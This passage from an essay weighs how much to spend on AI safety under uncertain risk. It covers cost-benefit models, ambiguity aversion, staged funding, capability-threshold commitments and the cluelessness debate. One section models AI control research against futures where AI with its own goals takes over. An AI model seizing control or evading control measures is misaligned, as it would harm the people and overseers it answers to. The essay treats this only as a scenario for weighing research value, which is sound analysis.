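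At the best level of spending, the last unit of consumption given up costs as much as the reduction in risk is worth:

1/(1 − *x*)² = *k* × *m* × *r*₀ × *V* × exp(−*kx*).

The first four terms on the right multiply to 4.23, and both sides equal about 1.41 when *x* is 0.158. The model therefore gives a budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the budget to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the budget to 23.2%. These figures count only people alive today. Caring about one future generation as well raises the 15.8% budget to 29.5%.

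To allow for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones drew them at random 10 million times from the ranges in the table and found the best budget for each draw. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the draws, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

This average can differ from the funder's best budget, because each simulated society knows its own inputs and the funder does not. Suppose the initial risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, with the other inputs at their baseline. The best budgets for those two risks are zero and about 22%, which average 11%. But a funder who doesn't know which risk is real should act on the mean risk of 1% and spend 15.8%. Jones's procedure also represents each unknown input by a single precise distribution, so it doesn't help a reader who doubts that the risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0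 and 2%.

A more serious problem is that the baseline budget exceeds what removing the risk is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about 1.2 years of GDP per person. Spread over ten years, that is 12% of GDP a year to remove the entire risk, but the baseline budget is 15.8% a year to remove a third of it. The equations appear to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

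Counting all ten years of cost means dividing 4.23 by ten, which gives 0.423. Because this is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending at the baseline risk. A budget of 15.8% would then require an initial risk of 10%, and one of 8.3% would require 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median risk estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although the questions were not about the next ten years.

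These equations come from a March 2025 working paper. Jones's published chapter keeps the main claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The claim is reasonable for someone who thinks the risk is several per cent or who gives weight to future generations, but the working paper's arithmetic does not support it for a selfish public facing a 1% risk.

The model's recommended budget also depends heavily on who supplies the forecast. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' final median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Even if all that risk fell within the next decade, the corrected equation would give a budget of zero for the sceptics' forecast and about 23% of GDP for the concerned group's. Maximality would permit any budget in between.

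Shulman and Thornley agree with Jones that the case for spending much more to prevent catastrophes does not have to depend on the welfare of distant generations. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough, and that democratic governments could not act on the longtermist argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

A higher risk does not always strengthen the case for spending. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies a danger that returns every year. If the chance of extinction is *M* a year, a benefit *t* years away counts for only (1 − *M*)^*t* of its value, so people who accept the danger become more impatient. With a steady population and no other reason to discount, the future is worth 1/*M* years of today's welfare. Lowering *M* from 2% to 1% raises that value from 50 years to 100, but lowering *M* from 5% to 4% raises it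 only from 20 to 25. In Jones's model, by contrast, survivors are safe afterwards, so a larger risk makes prevention more valuable. Which model fits AI depends on whether solving the problem once would end the danger.

### When disliking ambiguity lowers the budget

In the first table, every cautious rule led to a larger budget than the best guess did. This happened because the programme saves most when H is most likely, which may not be true of other safety measures.

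In economics, self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection reduces its probability. Backups and a quick way to disconnect an AI system are self-insurance, while keeping a dangerous capability out of the system is self-protection. A funder who considers only expected losses values halving the probability of H exactly as much as halving the damage. The value of either kind of measure depends on how its saving varies across the credal set.

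| Effect of the measure | Best guess | Minimax regret | Smooth model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the damage or the probability | 5 | 8 | 11.6 | 15 |
| Lowers the probability by 0.02, whatever it is | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowers a probability of 0.02 to 0, but one of 0.30 only to 0.29 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |

The last measure might be a training method that works well if AI systems turn out to be easy to control and poorly if they don't. The more a funder dislikes ambiguity, the less they will pay for such a method.

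Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, prove general results of this kind using the smooth model. They show that someone averse to ambiguity acts like a more pessimistic person who is neutral about it. Such a person replaces the average probability with

*p̂* = Σ *μ*(*p*) × *p* × *φ*′(*U*(*p*)) / Σ *μ*(*p*) × *φ*′(*U*(*p*)),

where *μ*(*p*) is the weight on each probability, *U*(*p*) is the expected utility under it and *φ*′ is the slope of *φ*. The slope is steeper where expected utility is lower, so the worse probabilities count for more.

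Greater pessimism always makes self-insurance against a loss more attractive when only two outcomes are possible. Its effect on self-protection depends on who bears the cost and when. Suppose a person has 200 units, would lose 100 if H occurred, and has logarithmic utility, so that a unit is worth twice as much to them after the loss. The table shows how much they would pay for a small measure, per unit of loss prevented or per 0.01 reduction in the probability of H.

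| Probability they act on | Price for preventing 1 unit of loss | Price for lowering the probability by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.26 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.07 |

A person who acts on 0.30 pays more for self-insurance but less for self-protection. Lowering the probability by 0.01 raises utility by the same amount in both rows. But the person must pay for self-protection even if H occurs, when they can least afford it, and a pessimist thinks H is more likely.

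Alary and colleagues' result for self-protection holds under four conditions:

- The ambiguity is only about how likely the bad outcome is. If it does not occur, the odds of everything else are known.
- The measure lowers every probability in the set by the same amount, or lowers the high ones by less.
- People become less averse to a gamble of a given size as they get richer.
- The bad outcome is bad enough. It must leave people poorer than the sure wealth at which an extra unit would be worth as much as it is, on average, across the other outcomes.

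If the last condition fails but the outcome is still worse than the alternatives as a whole, a measure that lowers every probability equally becomes more attractive to people who dislike ambiguity. Removing a risk entirely is always worth more to them, because it also removes the ambiguity.

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, reached the opposite conclusion about self-protection. Alary and colleagues explain that the two results are compatible. Snow assumed two outcomes and a measure that lowers every probability by the same proportion, so it removes more from 0.30 than from 0.02, as in the first row of the earlier table. Under these assumptions, ambiguity aversion raises spending on both self-protection and self-insurance.

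The timing of the payment also matters. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) models people who pay for protection one period before they learn whether the loss occurs, so the payment no longer comes out of what the loss leaves behind. In this model, ambiguity aversion raises spending on both kinds of measure if the effort does not increase the ambiguity and people mind ambiguity less as they become better off. Safety research resembles Berger's case more closely, since funders pay for it years before H could occur. Whether the research would increase the ambiguity is harder to check, because nobody knows whether a research programme would remove more risk from a dangerous world or from a fairly safe one.

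Laboratory evidence gives no reason to expect people to spend more on prevention when the odds are unclear. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015) reports an experiment in which participants who could not buy insurance spent more on precautions when they knew the probability of a loss than when it was ambiguous.

Climate economists have asked the same question with better data. In 2013 Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal added the smooth ambiguity model to DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy. Their set consisted of the many different probability distributions that scientists had published for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Greater ambiguity aversion raised the value of a given plan for cutting emissions. The increase was small under DICE's usual assumptions about damage, but it could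 be very large if damage rose steeply at high temperatures.

Cutting emissions resembles the programme that halves the loss, because it helps most under the distributions that predict the most warming. The climate result therefore supports a larger budget for AI safety only if safety work would also help most where the danger is greatest. Climate modellers can use physics and estimates of damage to calculate how much emissions cuts would help under each distribution, but AI funders mostly have to guess how much safety work would help.

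### Dividing a budget among several dangers

A donor who maximises expected value gives only to the best cause until its returns fall below those of the next. The philosopher Lara Buchak has examined when a donor who dislikes ambiguity should split the money instead. Suppose a donor has $200 and can give to two charities. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 unit if it doesn't. For each charity, the chance that its approach works is either 0.25 or 0.75, and the donor doesn't know which.

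If the charities rely on rival theories, one's chance may be 0.75 exactly when the other's is 0.25. Giving everything to one charity then has an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5 units, while splitting the money gives 3. A donor who goes by the worst case should split. If both chances could be 0.25 together, the worst case is 2.5 even with splitting, so splitting offers no protection. A safety funder therefore has a reason to support two lines of research that depend on opposite assumptions about how AI systems will behave, but not two that would fail together.

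The argument also depends on what other people fund. If most donors already support the first charity, a donor who wants to reduce the ambiguity in the overall result may do best to give everything to the second.

Buchak also compares a programme that certainly does 1 unit of good with one that reduces the chance of a 100-unit catastrophe by 0.01 on average. If that reduction could be anything from 0 to 0.02, the second programme is worth between 0 and 2 units, so a donor who dislikes ambiguity prefers the first. This attitude leads to less spending on prevention here because the ambiguity is about whether prevention will work. It led to more in the funder's case, where the ambiguity was about how likely the catastrophe was. Buchak separates dislike of ambiguity from dislike of risk, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known and favours preventing the catastrophe.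 Someone with both attitudes could choose either programme.

People also make mistakes when they divide money among known risks. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave participants a hypothetical $100 million to divide among three independent threats to humanity. For each threat, participants learned the chance of disaster and how far the money would reduce it. Humanity survives only if it survives all three, so the aim is to maximise a product:

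(*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × (*s*₃ + *a*₃*v*₃),

where *s* is the chance of surviving a threat with no spending, *v* is the money spent on it and *a* is the improvement per dollar.

The best plan starts with the threat that has the lowest ratio of *s* to *a*. Spending raises that ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the plan divides money between the two threats to keep their ratios equal. A low chance of survival therefore makes a threat a higher priority. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives 3.2%.

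In the first experiment, 783 people completed the task and passed an attention check. They correctly gave more to threats that money could reduce more, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Elga and colleagues ran further versions, with 2,072 participants in all, and the pattern persisted even when the instructions emphasised the chances of survival.

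The mistake matters most when some threats are very likely to be fatal. Between a 90% and a 98% chance of survival, the product rule changes the priority by a factor of only 1.09, so a funder whose best guess for H is 0.10 could safely ignore the rule. The participants also knew all the probabilities, and when probabilities are ambiguous, some of the even spreading that counted as an error in the experiment could be a sensible hedge of the kind Buchak describes.

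### Paying in stages

A funder need not commit the whole budget at once. Suppose that for 1 unit they can prepare the safety programme now, and then pay the remaining 4 units only if next year's best model passes the hacking test. As before, a pass has a probability of 0.6 if H is going to occur and 0.15 if it is not. The expected cost of this plan is

1 + 4 × (0.15 + 0.45*p*) + 70*p* = 1.6 + 71.8*p*.

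The term 70*p* is the expected loss from H. The programme halves this loss only in the 60% of cases where the test gives a warning.

| Plan | Expected loss, including cost, if *p* = 0.02 | If *p* = 0.10 | If *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Full programme now | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Prepare, then decide after the test | 3.0 | 8.8 | 23.1 |

The best-guess funder narrowly prefers to wait for the test. The maxmin and minimax regret funders still buy the full programme now, because the test misses too many real dangers. If the test gave a warning in 90% of the cases where H was coming, the staged plan would cost 1.6 + 58*p*. Its worst case would then equal the full programme's 19 units, and minimax regret would favour it. A better test can therefore save money, but a funder who relies on a poor one may spend too little when H is coming.

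The maxmin funder would also have to commit to the plan in advance. After a failed test, the upper probability of H would still be 0.168, above the break-even point of 0.08, so they would want to buy the programme anyway.

Robust decision making, a planning method from RAND, extends this approach to many measures and many possible futures. Planners also agree in advance on signs that should make them revisit the plan. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to government preparations for an AI crisis and contrasts it with risk registers, which rank dangers by likelihood. An influenza pandemic topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, but UK planners did not anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

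The researchers built scenarios for four threats: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat they used three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and included a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then asked which government capabilities would help in each scenario and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Getting institutions to act and organising a joint international response came near the top under most of the rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. That rule favoured the power to contain AI systems already in use.

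If that agreement held up, a government could start with those capabilities before deciding how cautious to be. But the pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and Mengesha and colleagues say their specific ranking is tentative. A ranking also does not determine how much to spend on each capability.

### Commitments that depend on a threshold

Some AI developers have adopted if-then commitments, which set out in advance the safety measures they will take if a system reaches a dangerous capability threshold. These commitments don't require predicting when that will happen, but somebody still has to judge whether it has. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers publish quite different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm when a developer has crossed one.

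In November 2026, Anthropic reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

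Anthropic's observations had put its July models very close to the threshold. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

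If a rule requires nothing at 1.97 and a full response at 2, a small measurement error can determine whether any response is required. Test scores also reveal faster progress late, after the research behind a new model is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. It is therefore sensible to let expectations count, so that the company can act before the evidence is complete.

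Outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The removed evidence included forecasts for future models, and the assessment does not say which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

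"Expect" also needs a definition. Suppose a developer puts the probability of a doubling within the next year between 0.4 and 0.8. If the policy takes effect when the lower bound passes 0.5, the developer can wait, but if it takes effect when the upper bound does, the developer must act now. Unless the policy specifies which bound to use, the developer it is meant to constrain can choose.

Different measures can also be worth funding at different probabilities. If a measure costs *c* units and prevents a share *h* of a 100-unit loss, its break-even probability is *c*/(100*h*). Keeping detailed records of what AI systems do inside a laboratory might cost 0.2 units and prevent 5% of the loss from H, so it would be worth doing once the probability of H reached 0.04. A long pause in development that cost 20 units and prevented 80% of the loss would be worth doing once the probability reached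 0.25. A funder with a best guess of 0.10 would pay for the records but not the pause, while a maxmin funder with an upper probability of 0.30 would pay for either.

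## Can we tell whether safety work helps at all?

For most of the prices so far, we assumed that the funder knows how much a safety measure will reduce the loss. Suppose instead that *h*, the share of the loss from H that the programme prevents, could be anything from −10% to 60%. A negative *h* means that the programme increases the loss, for example because a laboratory trusts the new safeguards and releases a system it would otherwise have held back. If *p* is the probability of H, the expected net gain at a price of 4 units is 100*ph* − 4.

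| Probability of H | Loss rises by 10% | Loss falls by 50% | Loss falls by 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −4.2 | −3 | −2.8 |
| 0.10 | −5 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.30 | −7 | +11 | +14 |

The range of expected gains was −3 to +11 and is now −7 to +14. The wider range affects some funders much more than others.

- A maxmin funder refuses, because the largest expected loss is 37 units with the programme and 30 without it. When the programme was sure to halve the loss, this funder would have paid up to 15 units. Now they would turn it down even if it were free, since 33 is still worse than 30.
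- Under minimax regret, the funder still buys, because paying has a largest regret of 7 and refusing has one of 14. The most they would pay falls only from 8 units to 7.5.
- Maximality permits either choice, even at a price of zero.
- A funder with a best guess of 0.10 for H pays only if their best guess for *h* is at least 40%. The midpoint of the range is 25%, which would save 2.5 units for a price of 4.

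So a worst-case rule supports heavy spending on safety only if the funder is confident that the spending will help. The maxmin funder would again choose to buy the programme if they were sure it would remove at least 2/15 (about 13%) of the loss. For them, a small chance that the programme backfires matters more than whether the upper probability of H is 0.20 or 0.40.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

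Philosophers call it cluelessness when we can't tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Stopping to give a stranger directions, as in the earlier example, is a simple case, because for every story in which the delay leads to harm, there is an equally plausible one in which hurrying past does. Greaves argues, against the philosopher James Lenman, that in such cases we can give the paired stories equal credence and decide by the effects we can foresee.

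In complex cases there are real reasons on both sides, but they are not symmetrical and nobody knows how to weigh them. The programme is a complex case because the reasons to think that safeguards stop attacks are quite different from the reasons to think that they make laboratories careless. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

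Andreas Mogensen combined complex cluelessness with maximality and applied the result to charity. A donation to a malaria charity saves lives now, but it could also slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a donation saves one life for certain and changes the chance of extinction by at most one in a trillion in either direction. If 10¹⁵ people could live in the future, the change in extinction risk is worth between −1,000 and +1,000 lives. The donation's total effect then ranges from −999 to +1,001 lives, so maximality permits the donor to keep the money.

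Mogensen concluded that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, while also giving the far future its full weight and reflecting how uncertain we are about it. This conclusion is hard to avoid for someone who accepts maximality and counts every future person, but much easier to avoid for a funder who counts only the losses from H over ten years.

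### The unawareness argument

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 19 June 2026) extends the problem from charity to every choice. The essay restates the argument of an earlier series as three premises about preferences based on an impartial comparison of all the consequences, for everyone, everywhere and at any time.

1. The normative premise: to justify such a preference for A over B, you need to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
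2. The conceptual premise: if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting that idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
3. The empirical premise: because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

The conceptual premise introduces imprecision. It rejects both precise expected values and the idea that we must always form a best guess about which option is better. The empirical premise adds that the imprecision is severe enough to block every comparison. The normative premise does not mention imprecision, and someone with precise credences could accept it.

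A funder persuaded by the case for credal sets can hold a range of 0.02 to 0.30 for H without accepting that every range of expected gains includes zero. They can accept the conceptual premise and still reject the empirical one. Giving up credal sets may not be enough to avoid the conclusion, because DiGiovanni notes that the argument does not depend on that particular model.

### A model of AI safety work

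The series tests the empirical premise on research into AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have harmful goals. It sorts the long-run future into four kinds:

- AI with goals of its own takes over and settles space.
- Benevolent people settle space.
- Malevolent people settle space.
- Something else happens.

If the research changes the probability of each future by Δ*pᵢ*, and each future has value *Vᵢ*, its total effect is

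Σ Δ*pᵢ* × *Vᵢ*,

where the four changes in probability add up to zero.

Suppose the research lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.02. Of that probability, 0.01 shifts to futures run by benevolent people, 0.001 to futures run by malevolent people and 0.009 to other futures. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a value of 0.7, a future run by benevolent people 2, a future run by malevolent people −0.2 and any other future 0. The expected value then changes by −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058, so the research helps. If a future run by benevolent people has a value of only 0.2, the change is −0.0122, so the research does harm.

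| What differs between the two cases | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| A future run by benevolent people is worth 2 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.005 or raises it by 0.005 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Probability taken from an AI takeover goes to benevolent people, or mostly to other futures that are worse | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The rows show two ways a plan can fail. People may misjudge how good their intended outcome would be, or whether their work makes it more likely. A funder worried about H faces mainly the second problem, since hardly anyone doubts that H would be bad for the people it harmed.

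The inputs are guesses, as the series acknowledges, so the model shows only that the sign can change within these ranges, not that the ranges are reasonable. In the first row's worse case, a future run by AI with goals of its own is worth more than three times as much as one run by benevolent people, and many readers would leave that possibility out of their credal set. But with the row's other inputs, the research does harm whenever the benevolent future is worth less than 1.42, about twice the value of the AI one, because half of the probability taken from an AI takeover goes to futures worth nothing or less. In the third row, the research can do harm even though the benevolent future is worth six times as much as the AI one, because most of the probability taken from a takeover may go to other futures that are worse than the takeover.

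### Is a reasonable range that wide?

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill hold that the case for improving the far future still stands under any plausible degree of imprecision in our probabilities. In their view, every probability function in any reasonable credal set implies that work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

DiGiovanni replies that this understates how easily such work can backfire. Early warnings about AI may have helped inspire the founding of the laboratories now racing to build it. Research meant to control AI could also speed up its development or make companies complacent. Greaves and MacAskill themselves discuss a medieval altruist who tries to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thinks of promoting science. DiGiovanni takes such reversals as evidence that more are coming.

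The history is a good reason to include some harmful effects in the range for safety work as a whole, but a weaker reason to include them for every project, because most of the examples are attempts to change what other people believe or do. Keeping offline backups of a hospital's records has fewer ways to go wrong than a campaign to alert the world to superintelligence.

Greaves and MacAskill also argue that unawareness is no more of a challenge to expected value than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information about what will happen. DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off. Impartial altruists care about very fine details of the future, so they can't put a precise value on an outcome described only in outline. The difference is real, but the funder's figure of 100 units for H is also an average over events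 that nobody has described, and few people would call that figure meaningless.

### Acting on a best guess

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed", so nobody won the top prize of up to $50,000.

The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a researcher whose ideas the series draws on, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument holds up.

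One shortlisted entry, by Michael Dickens, defends acting on a best guess. Dickens points out that unawareness affects everyone. A person about to eat a sandwich can't list every way it might harm them, but eats it anyway. DiGiovanni had already argued in the series that we understand how sandwiches affect people and have a long record of eating them safely, but that neither is true of attempts to improve the whole future. Dickens objects that unawareness concerns whatever a person's understanding leaves out, and that past attempts to do good also provide some evidence about future ones, even if it is weaker than the evidence about sandwiches.

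DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. Two options become incomparable when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This is a sensible test, but someone has to judge which choices are arbitrary, and the empirical premise holds only if the ranking depends on such choices in every real decision.

Another shortlisted entry, by Jim Buhler, shows how hard it is to say where the failures begin. It starts with a button that would certainly wipe out humanity, which almost anyone who thinks extinction is bad would refuse to press. It then moves to less certain cases, such as stopping a superintelligent AI or a group of bioengineers from trying to kill everyone. The less likely an attempt is to succeed, the more likely it is that stopping it would deprive humanity of a warning that could have prevented a later disaster. Buhler's guide through these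 cases gives up before reaching a realistic one, but can't say exactly where the comparison stopped being justified.

Dickens also argues that good forecasters do better than chance on world politics without listing everything that could happen, and that forecasting the far future may just be a harder version of the same task. DiGiovanni replies in the series that political forecasts depend on familiar human behaviour, while the long-run effects of safety work depend on things like how a new kind of intelligence behaves. The forecasting tournament described earlier gives this reply some support, because forecasters' short-run accuracy did little to show whose long-run views to trust.

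Others defend best guesses by arguing that people who use precise numbers make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular. To say which method does better on average, you need to weight the decisions you are averaging over, and the dispute is about whether precise weights are justified. This reply is fair for the far future, where nobody can check the results, but less convincing when people will see the results, such as whether a safeguard stops the attacks it was built to stop.

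In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) suggests preferring simple, robust arguments to complicated, fragile ones. A funder would then trust "safeguards stop attacks" over a long story about how safeguards lead to disaster. DiGiovanni agrees that each complicated story is less likely to be true, but argues that there are a great many of them and that together they could outweigh the simple effect.

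### Grading how well a choice is justified

Magnus Vinding's entry, which shared second place, joins Mogensen and Thorstad in objecting that maximality gives too much power to a single member of the set. It would permit doing nothing even when acting might prevent a lifetime of torture and could at worst add a nanosecond of it. Vinding proposes that a choice can be justified to a degree, and offers a simple measure for comparing an action with doing nothing. If the range of expected gains includes zero, the degree is

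(lowest gain + highest gain) / (highest gain − lowest gain).

The score ranges from −1 to 1. A programme certain to halve the loss from H scores (−3 + 11)/14, or 0.57. The programme with the uncertain effect scores (−7 + 14)/21, or 0.33, so the case for it is weaker but still positive. With two options, this measure leads to the same choice as minimax regret, since both compare the funder's largest possible gain with their largest possible loss.

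To compare two options, Vinding divides the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by half the sum of the ranges' widths. The verdict on the programme then depends on how the funder measures its effects. If the funder counts gains over refusing, the programme still scores 0.33. If the funder counts total losses, the range is 4.8 to 37 units with the programme and 2 to 30 without it. The midpoints are 20.9 and 16, so the score is −0.16, which favours refusing.

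Clifton raised a general version of this problem, in which adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding answers that the reversal may be acceptable, because the background changes the total we expect from each option. That seems hard for a funder to accept, since they would have to decide whether to count losses or gains before finding out whether to pay. Clifton prefers to take the midpoint of the differences between the options, which gives 0.33 however the funder describes them, but Aldred and Tremlett quote Clifton's warning that this rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

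The judges had other doubts. Mogensen pointed out that whether to prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought the ends of the range were too vague to support even a graded verdict about the far future. The funder's score depends on those ends, and would turn negative if the programme could cut the loss by at most 36%. But the score would change gradually as the ends moved, which is an advantage over a rule that can switch from no verdict to a firm one after a tiny change at one end.

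Elliott Thornley, who wrote the winning entry, accepts maximality but argues that the conclusion still doesn't follow. In the earlier choice between two opposite bets and a sure 0.4 units, tossing a coin between the bets was better than the sure amount under every member of the set. Thornley generalises this to any option that isn't best under any member. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture of the other options beats it under every member. So if even one available action is never best, at least one preference is justified. Thornley thinks that giving exactly $5 to a certain charity is such an action, because no amount of reflection would make it look better than both $4.99 and $5.01.

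This is a strong objection to the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it offers little guidance. Clifton notes that some actions, perhaps including staying at a fairly responsible AI laboratory, can be best under one member and terrible under another. The funder has the same difficulty. If *p* is 0.30, paying is best when the programme cuts the loss by 60%, and refusing is best when it raises the loss by 10%.

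### Would the argument condemn learning?

If no action is better than any other, doing more research is no better than acting at random. Several critics found this hard to believe. In the series, DiGiovanni accepts this implication for impartial altruists. Research might draw attention to a plan that turns out worse than what people would have done otherwise, and saving money for later might lead others to neglect something urgent.

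I. J. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that getting the evidence leaves the outcomes unchanged. *The Learning Trap* approaches the question by simulating precise and imprecise agents. It argues, among other things, that exploring first and then using the best strategy found beats keeping to familiar ground. Someone who replied on the forum agrees that this is true given enough time, but points out that we don't know how much time there is or how much harm the exploring might do. A simulation can't establish either of these.

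The objection is more persuasive in the funder's case. Suppose the programme either works, cutting the loss by 60%, or backfires, raising it by 10%. A study costing 0.5 units would reveal which before the funder pays for the programme. The second column below uses a probability of 0.10 for H and an even chance that the programme works.

| Plan | Expected loss on the best guess | Largest expected loss | Largest regret |
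|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Buy now | 11.5 | 37 | 7 |
| Study first, and buy if it works | 9.5 | 30.5 | 3.3 |

The best-guess and minimax regret funders both choose the study. The maxmin funder refuses even the study, because the credal set includes certainty that the programme backfires, in which case the study wastes 0.5 units. The maxmin funder would buy the study if sure that the programme has at least a 1 in 28 chance of working, but would buy the programme without the study only if sure that the chance is at least 1 in 3.

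A study could have side effects too, such as showing attackers where the safeguards are weak. The funder can limit these by keeping the results confidential, but an altruist who counts effects on the whole future has no comparable way to limit the side effects of research.

### Three conclusions that people run together

Even if the unawareness argument shows that we are clueless about safety work, it does not show that the work is not worth funding. If funding it and refusing to are incomparable, refusing is not better, and the same argument would undermine the claim that the money would do more good elsewhere. The maxmin funder does refuse the uncertain programme, but only because that funder judges each option by its worst case.

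DiGiovanni concludes that impartial reasons do not settle the matter. Even this conclusion requires all three premises, and in a comment on the essay DiGiovanni says only that we are probably clueless now about every pair of actions. Much more evidence and better theories might change that.

Other reasons might still settle what to do. DiGiovanni says they can guide action, and mentions honesty and compassion. A government also has duties to the people it governs, and a laboratory has a duty not to endanger others with what it builds. Neither duty requires adding up consequences across the universe.

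*Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes one of the competition's judges on a difficulty with this answer. Any plausible morality implies that we should save two drowning children rather than one, all else equal. It must therefore involve comparing some consequences, and anyone who holds it must explain why doing so doesn't bring cluelessness back. One proposal, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide by the rest. The entry that shared second place with Vinding's defends a version in which we ask whether each person would be better or worse off. DiGiovanni objects in the series that consequences can be divided up in many ways, and that different divisions favour different actions.

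That objection is weaker against a duty to particular people. A health ministry that looks only at its own citizens over the next ten years does so because its job is to protect them, not because that grouping of consequences is convenient. DiGiovanni likewise regards the line between impartial and other reasons as less arbitrary than the lines that bracketing draws. The ministry must still estimate whether safety work would help its citizens, but it has far fewer effects to consider.

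Keeping options open can be justified as a way to improve the whole future or as a precaution for people now alive. The first justification faces the same objection as saving money or doing research. The second is ordinary prudence, and it favours measures that a funder can reverse, such as a trial of the programme at one laboratory before the rest adopt it. A trial could also show whether staff relax their other precautions once the safeguards are in place. If it established that the programme removes at least 13% of the loss, even the maxmin funder would pay the 4 units.
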